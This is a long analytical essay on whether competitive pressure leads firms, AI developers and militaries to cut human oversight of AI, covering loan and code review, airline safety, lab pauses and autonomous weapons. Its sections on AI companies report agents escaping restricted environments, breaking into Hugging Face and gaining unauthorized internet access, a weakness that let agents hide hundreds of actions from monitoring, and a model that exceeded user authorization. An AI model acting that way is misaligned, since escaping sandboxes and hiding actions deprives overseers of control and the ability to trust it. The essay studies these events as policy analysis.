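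AI can also make review cheaper. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check whether a creditor's court filing meets the requirements for winning by default when the person being sued doesn't respond. People who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25 per cent less time. They were doing the work with AI's help rather than checking a decision AI had already made. But if loan review became 25 per cent cheaper, the $20 review would cost $15, and the threshold with the better system would fall from $40,000 to $30,000. A review would have to cost $1.25 to bring the threshold back to $2,500.

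These experiments are also short, while a loan officer might spend years approving a system's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve after facing one request after another. They also expect a loss of skill. Together, these effects would slowly raise p₁ towards p₀ while the wages stayed the same.

### What happened to review at a software company

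Programming is the best place to observe this, because AI already does much of the work and the records are detailed. Programmers submit their changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues usually check before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

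The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

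The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per human reviewer. The company used AI reviewers to make up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
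| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these figures imply that people were commenting on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of what the company produced. AI's growing output can therefore reduce people's share of decisions even if no reviewer loses a job.

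It is hard to tell whether the company lost anything by this. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, in which case the company was right to drop them. But these measures only pick up faults that somebody notices quickly, not unexploited security holes or code that nobody will understand in three years.

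The study also doesn't include a rival company. The pressure came from the officer's target, and the company had unlimited AI budgets and was unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than to an average. The study is good evidence that human review declines when the volume of work rises, but not that the company would have lost customers by keeping it.

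Open-source software shows a similar change among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organizations. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author held steady at about 80 per cent where there was no sign of AI, but fell below 30 per cent for the heaviest users of AI agents. Those users' rate had already been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use. For other AI-assisted work, the gap was typically 8.1 percentage points, and it disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so a small number of very productive people probably account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less review, with most pull requests by a person and an AI together closing without any explicit review.

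Reviewing AI-generated code doesn't seem to be quicker, either. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but the AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to completion.

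In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software worker admitted approving an AI agent's requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another complained that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. Neither mentioned a competitor in these remarks, but employees often experience competition as pressure to meet deadlines.

### Whether the faster firms are winning

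If human oversight holds firms back, those that delegate more to AI should by now be pulling ahead in the industries where AI is strongest. So far, the gains from AI are much smaller at the end of the production process than at the beginning. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public records with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI use was less common.

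With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and finished only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a bottleneck, because people still have to do the later stages. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that the two work mainly as complements. A simplified version of their model, with one AI input X, one human input H and equal weights, shows how strong the effect is:

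Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1 and AI doubles X, output Y rises by 21 per cent. Even if X grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent, because H has not changed.

This both weakens and supports the second premise. A company that writes three times as much code as its rival doesn't yet have three times as much to sell, so the rival can be slower and still compete. But once AI has made the early stages fast, a firm gains little by speeding them up further and a lot by removing the human stage that delays the work. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to do that by sending pull requests to AI reviewers. The human stages also include deciding what to build and preparing it for release, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the bottleneck is oversight.

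Surveys of business in general show a similar gap between activity and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, carried out in May and June. Among organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating earnings was unchanged at 37 per cent.

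Flat profits seem to count against the idea that delegation gives firms a decisive advantage, but they aren't conclusive. Profits could also stay flat if many firms cut their costs at once and competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. A firm that had kept its old methods would then be in trouble, even though its rivals were earning no more than before. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what happened to the firms that delegated less, and the survey doesn't follow their market shares.

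About 6 per cent of respondents said that AI had brought their organization significant value and at least 5 per cent of its operating earnings. These organizations were more likely than the others to have set rules for when a person must check AI's output. The group has only 92 respondents, and firms that use AI heavily have more reason to write such rules. Still, the result counts against the view that the most successful users of AI are the ones who stop checking it.

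In 2025, 32 per cent of the survey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent reported that it had, while 39 per cent expected it to do so in the next year. Boards that automate because they expect their rivals to do so could similarly be overestimating how soon those rivals will act.

### Competition that rewards safety

Airlines are a strong counterexample to the idea that competition erodes safety. American airlines have competed on fares since deregulation in 1978, and several of the largest have gone bankrupt, so they have had little money to spare, yet they have become very safe. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, counts about 185,000 deaths in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began, but puts the risk of dying on a US airline over the previous five years at almost zero. That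 period includes the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

The break-even rule explains part of this. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators usually find the cause, and the airline and the manufacturer bear much of the loss. If a crash costs an airline $500 million, a $20 check on each flight pays for itself even if it prevents one crash in 25 million flights. A bank, by contrast, may never learn that it turned down a sound business.

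Rules explain another part of airlines' safety record. Regulators require two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one. The record is therefore partly an example of coordination, and it is hard to say how safe airlines would have been on competition alone. Rules can even speed up the use of AI. Hunt (2020), then a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *Fortune* that without smart regulation, AI for aviation and health care would remain "always a few years away". He advised business leaders to help develop such rules and worry less that they would slow progress.

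The Boeing 737 MAX suggests some caution about relying on the market to penalize unsafe products. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its flight software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. The unsafe product did weaken Boeing's competitive position, but only years after the design decisions that made it unsafe.

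In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the regulator concluded the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding. A firm can evidently lose its place in a market through a poor safety record and a lack of candour about it.

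But Waymo's taxis don't have a person at the wheel either. Competition in this industry rewards safe driving, whether a person or software does it. The same could become true of aircraft. An airline that competes on safety will want pilots as long as they make flights safer, but it would want to remove them if software eventually flew more safely alone. Competition on safety therefore protects human oversight only where people still improve the result. Once they don't, an industry that competes on safety may remove them even sooner than one that doesn't.

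Insurance could strengthen the case for human review in less visible industries. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can verify AI's work to gain an advantage by guaranteeing the outcome, and a market to develop for insuring it. A bank might then pay a lower premium if officers checked its large loans. This would make some of its borrowers' losses matter to the bank, provided that the borrowers could claim for them. But an insurer would have no reason to reward the bank for employing the officers if it found from its records that they didn't reduce claims.

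### Where the premise holds

Human review is most likely to make a firm lose ground to competitors when AI rarely errs, customers compare prices and speed, and the firm escapes most of the damage from its mistakes. Small online loans and much ordinary programming fit this description. Review does not put a firm at a disadvantage where people still catch expensive errors that the firm would have to pay for, or where customers will pay extra for a person's judgment. Any disadvantage is small where every competitor has to review to the same standard. As AI improves, review will become a disadvantage for many more decisions, unless the stakes or firms' liability also rise.

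The most direct test would compare the sales of similar firms with and without human review over several years, and none of these studies does that. Most evidence on oversight also predates AI agents that work alone for long periods, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges. Records of who approved what don't show whether the reviewer actually checked the proposal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also proposes occasionally giving them a wrong proposal to see if they notice, which the system would block before it could do harm. If a bank did this with its loan officers and also checked a sample of the system's unreviewed decisions, it could estimate p₀ and p₁ for itself and tell whether the loan officers it was dismissing cost more than they saved.

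## What AI companies have done when caution cost them ground

The companies developing the most capable AI systems are a good place to look for selection pressure. They compete hard, their leaders say they fear losing control of what they build, and several have published commitments that outsiders can compare with their conduct. They also have rich investors, so they can probably withstand losing ground better than most firms.

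Competition could make an AI company *race*, meaning develop AI faster than it thinks safe, or remove people from decisions. Either can happen without the other, though many writers merge them. A company could race while a person approved every experiment, or it could stop releasing models while AI systems ran its research. The selection explanation is about removing people, but most of what AI companies have promised, abandoned or paused is about racing. That record is still relevant because it shows what a company does when a precaution it believes in would put it behind.

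### A promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied levels of AI capability to sets of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

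Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, and gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. By the time a longer laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

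A company with no competitors would still face some of these difficulties, such as measuring how dangerous its models were or keeping out a foreign intelligence service, but it could stop until it had solved them. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic's main argument against stopping is that the risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

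The new policy therefore separates the precautions that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. This roughly fits the selection explanation, under which a company facing competitive pressure would keep the precautions it can take alone without falling behind and make the rest depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic made the change before its models reached the higher levels, so it was anticipating the effects of a pause rather than responding to customers it had lost during one.

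Critics saw the new policy as a retreat. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models and would now rely on its own judgment of whether the benefits exceeded the risks. He credited the company with admitting this before a particular release forced it to.

The earlier history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts against the selection explanation. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the safeguards for the policy's third level, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. Companies evidently copy each other's caution as well as their haste, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the European Union later began to require documents of this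 kind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. This pressure works best for practices that would set a company back less than losing researchers would, which is more likely to be true of a filter than of an open-ended halt in training.

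### What the companies say they cannot do alone

In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff at AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both press on. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, said that survival required coordination to slow down.

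Amodei took a similar position in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether they kept their safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some of it.

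Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports how two rivals reacted. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that says it can't slow down alone has an excuse for not slowing down. It may also want rules that suit it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares, though he chose to take it at face value. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, the founder of an AI video company objected that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers if only firms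 with large legal teams could comply.

The promise to admit evaluators is a small test of how far the companies will go without an agreement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the promise but concluded in December that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the same full access as an employee. He thought this was partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property, which is valuable mainly because they have competitors.

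A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk in the United States, according to Lawfare, because the relevant competition law applies to agreements between firms. An agreement to pause together could violate that law. Companies therefore have the most legal freedom to pause alone, which they say puts them at the greatest disadvantage.

### What the pauses covered

If no company could afford to slow down alone, none should have done so. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did, more than once.

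OpenAI acted first, after the attack on Hugging Face. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. That month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

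OpenAI paused again after another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and internally running its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that the exercise also exposed one in Brotli, a compression tool used in much web software. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and cut off internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

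In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, after its researchers raised concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized, or at telling them what kind of work it had done.

Meta is a weaker example. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

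Anthropic made the longest halt in training. On 30 November its CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

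| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor after about seven weeks |
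| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

None of these stopped a whole company. Smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's delay, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all. He also moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This was a sacrifice, since those engineers could have spent the time making a better product.

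### Whether rivals gained

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its lead. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman nevertheless wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause may have shrunk OpenAI's lead without ending it, but nobody outside the company can check by how much.

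While Anthropic held back, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which reports this, is a hostile repost of news and reactions and is weak evidence for anything beyond the releases. Developers plan and train such models over months, so Google would probably have released these anyway. The effect of Anthropic's delay should appear later, when the model it would have finished is missing from the market.

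Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, so the sale is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

More restraint may follow. Staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the laboratory or stopping the training of more capable ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company has announced that it will do either for its whole next generation of models. On 22 November, five days after OpenAI released its new flagship model, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit on capability until they can monitor their models better.

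### Why the companies could afford to stop

Perhaps competition is weaker than the companies claim. A company that can raise $81 billion will not go bankrupt because it releases a model six weeks late, and its business customers may not switch suppliers each time a rival leads a ranking. Zuckerberg's remarks fit this reading, since he reported a delay at his own company while denying that everyone needed to slow down. If so, AI developers face too little competitive pressure for the third premise to hold, at least for now.

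Caution may also have been in OpenAI's financial interest. Both of its pauses in training followed an escape by its own agents, and it has told more than 100 organizations about the agents' unauthorized activity. By then, another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a harsher law. In terms of the rule for when human review pays, both the loss from an error and the company's share of that loss had grown. A company that cared only about profit might also have stopped for 11 days, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI gave anything up.

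This explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well. Amodei says neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused it. But Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own earlier in the year, and it was asking Congress for a law that would also bind its rivals. A voluntary delay makes such a request more convincing, and the company loses less ground to its rivals if the request succeeds.

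The pauses may have been too short to matter. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, OpenAI's 11 days used up about an eighth of a typical lead, which a company could easily tolerate. Anthropic's six weeks would use up nearly half, and he calls that "very substantial". Research that continues during a pause reduces the loss, but a company that expected to be ruined by falling behind would be unlikely to take that risk.

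The second reading explains OpenAI's conduct best. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that developers have some room to be cautious, and it counts against any version of the selection explanation in which competition leaves them no choice. It doesn't show that they have much room, and Amodei still says a complete halt to development is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

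The most informative evidence would come from a long pause by a company that had already fallen behind, with no recent incident and no law in prospect. If the company kept to the pause and retained most of its customers, competitive pressure would be weaker than claimed. If it gave up its safety targets because a rival was increasing its lead, selection pressure would be the better explanation. And if companies stopped pausing after a year in which no agents escaped and Congress lost interest, caution had probably been to their advantage in 2026.

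Anthropic's decision in January could provide some of this evidence. An extension while Google and OpenAI released better models would suggest that competition leaves considerable room for caution. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have either met its security goals or lowered them. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the goals were in November, and the embedded evaluators would need enough access to say whether Anthropic had met them.

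### The work that AI does inside the companies

A pause in training is weak evidence of whether people still direct the work. By the companies' own figures, AI now does much of it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at the major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

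These figures measure work more than control, since an engineer may still check every line that Claude writes. The companies also sell these models, so they have a reason to advertise how much the models can do. But a jump from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is large enough to matter even if the ratings are generous.

It is less clear that a laboratory would fall behind if it kept people in charge of this work. Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build its successors is the main reason progress has sped up since the summer. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and less to automation. If Pachocki is right, the second premise was still weak for AI research in 2026, and a laboratory could have kept people in charge without losing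 much ground. He thinks this could change in 2027, when AI may begin to help find improvements in pretraining. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first of OpenAI's public models that the company has rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

Both companies say they want people to stay involved. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher and keeping people in the loop of self-improvement as parts of the same goal. Meeting that goal will require oversight that works in practice. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety research groups, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses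 that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

Withholding a model from the public wouldn't keep people involved in these decisions either, because the company could still use the model for research. It might even use the model more, because it wouldn't have to share the computing power with customers.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model internally for research on improving the capabilities of later models. This rule gives people time to study the new model, but it exempts safety work and doesn't stop Anthropic from continuing the capabilities research with older models.

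Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times the 14 days Anthropic imposes on itself. The gap is about the closest thing there is to a measure of how much human oversight a leading developer gives up because it has rivals. It is a rough measure, because Amodei has said the 14 days may grow, and a company trying out a new rule might start small even without competitors.

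## What states have done under military and economic rivalry

Armies have begun to hand machines decisions that soldiers used to make, and officials often cite competition with a rival as the reason. Slow human decisions put a state at a disadvantage most obviously in war. But governments have also given up some useful weapons, and a state that chooses badly today will very probably still exist in fifty years, whereas a bank is less likely to survive that long.

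### Where a person is too slow

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second. It will arrive in about 29 seconds. If an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only five in that time, so five missiles in a salvo of ten would get through even if every shot hit. To deal with this problem, the US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980. It can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands by to stop it.

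Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Pilots steer many of them by radio, and a drone usually misses if the enemy jams its signal in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reported in 2025 that software which takes over the steering raised the share of hits from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army that had needed about seven drones for each hit would need one or two.

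But in most of these attacks the pilot has already picked the target, so the software takes over the flying more than the choice of what to attack. Both armies also keep pilots in control by flying drones that unspool a thin optical cable, which radio jammers can't block. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but its use shows that jamming works against radio links rather than human control itself.

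In cyber operations, an intruder can spread through a network in minutes, so a defender who waits for permission to disconnect a computer may be too late. Attackers may also have no contact with their weapon. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, had to act without an operator because the plant it attacked had no internet connection.

Speed is worth less when a wrong shot does more harm than a missed one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, although Iraq had almost nothing in the air. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles as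 false. His case meets the rule for when review is worthwhile, because acting on a false warning could have started a nuclear war, while a few minutes of doubt would have done little harm.

The second premise is therefore strongest for decisions that must be made in seconds. Governments usually have days or weeks to decide whether to go to war, and a minister who delegates a ship's defence to a machine still makes that decision. Replacing soldiers with machines matters more for control of the state, because a government would no longer need an army whose members could refuse an order.

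### Three levels of human involvement

The Pentagon distinguishes three levels, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* compares with the terms that scholars use.

| What the person does | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the target, or a specific group of targets, before the attack | Semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop" | Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 |
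| Watches the weapon and can stop it | Operator-supervised, or "human on the loop" | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Switches the weapon on and has no further part | Autonomous | Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar stations since the early 1990s |

The level of autonomy depends on orders as well as engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Some armies evidently delegate less than their equipment allows. Russia may have delegated more. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that can choose and attack a target without any radio contact. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and Just Security says only that the drone can "reportedly" do this.

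A person can also lose influence over an attack under the arrangement in the first row of the table. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy a particular formation of tanks sighted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions don't settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

Or the person may approve too many targets to consider any of them properly. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently. If the officers' account is right, people approved the targets but provided little oversight, because the number of suggestions left little time for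 review, much as the amount of code did at the software company.

### What the American and Chinese governments allow

American policy leaves a lot of room for delegation. Its main text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation.

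CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explained that the Pentagon's directive didn't ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does, and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in it. Proposed autonomous weapons had to pass a demanding review by senior officials unless they were exempt, as cyber weapons were. The revision made the procedure clearer without adding major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Just Security infers that the United States doesn't currently authorize fully autonomous weapons for attack, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

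Since then, the pressure has been to move faster. In June 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that the president wanted the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House memorandum on military AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new text seems to have appeared by late November. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times reported his complaint that the military's procedures could not keep up with changes in warfare.

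A Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones shows how rivalry can make it more trouble for officials to refuse a request than to approve it. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprints the announcement as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who approve these systems must treat delay as an operational risk. An official who turns down a request has to send written reasons to a task force, and if nobody acts within 30 days, the case goes to Hegseth's office. The memorandum covers permission to use equipment, not decisions to fire, and it leaves the safety laws in place. It does not mention any battle that the United States lost by being slow.

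Congress has moved partly in the other direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require operator supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop each one, and records of how it chose its targets. The law would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Yet the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the senators evidently thought oversight was compatible with heavy use.

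China has told the United Nations that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper defines these as weapons that meet five conditions at once: they are lethal, work without human intervention through their whole task, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Such a ban would restrict China very little, because no military would want a weapon it couldn't stop. Chinese military writers have been more candid about the future of war. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, describes some who foresaw a point at which human thinking could no longer keep up with machines in combat. American officers read these forecasts, although they come from officers and scholars and are not government policy.

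### The talks in Geneva

If relying on human judgment puts an army at a disadvantage only when its enemies do without it, a treaty on autonomous weapons would solve the problem. States have discussed one for more than a decade under a convention on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on a binding agreement, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Government experts had already settled what an agreement might contain but left open whether it would be binding (News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026)).

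A conference in November was supposed to start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and four other countries wanted a treaty within a year, but all 128 parties to the convention have to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a report in the Guardian, describes an all-night session that ended without a mandate for a treaty. The United States also opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years.

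NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that extending the talks creates no new restrictions. This outcome fits the first premise fairly well, since campaigners blamed the major military powers for resisting stronger language. The 163 votes are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because many of the states that cast them had no plans to build such weapons and would give up nothing by banning them.

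### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government and armed forces had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put a model on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

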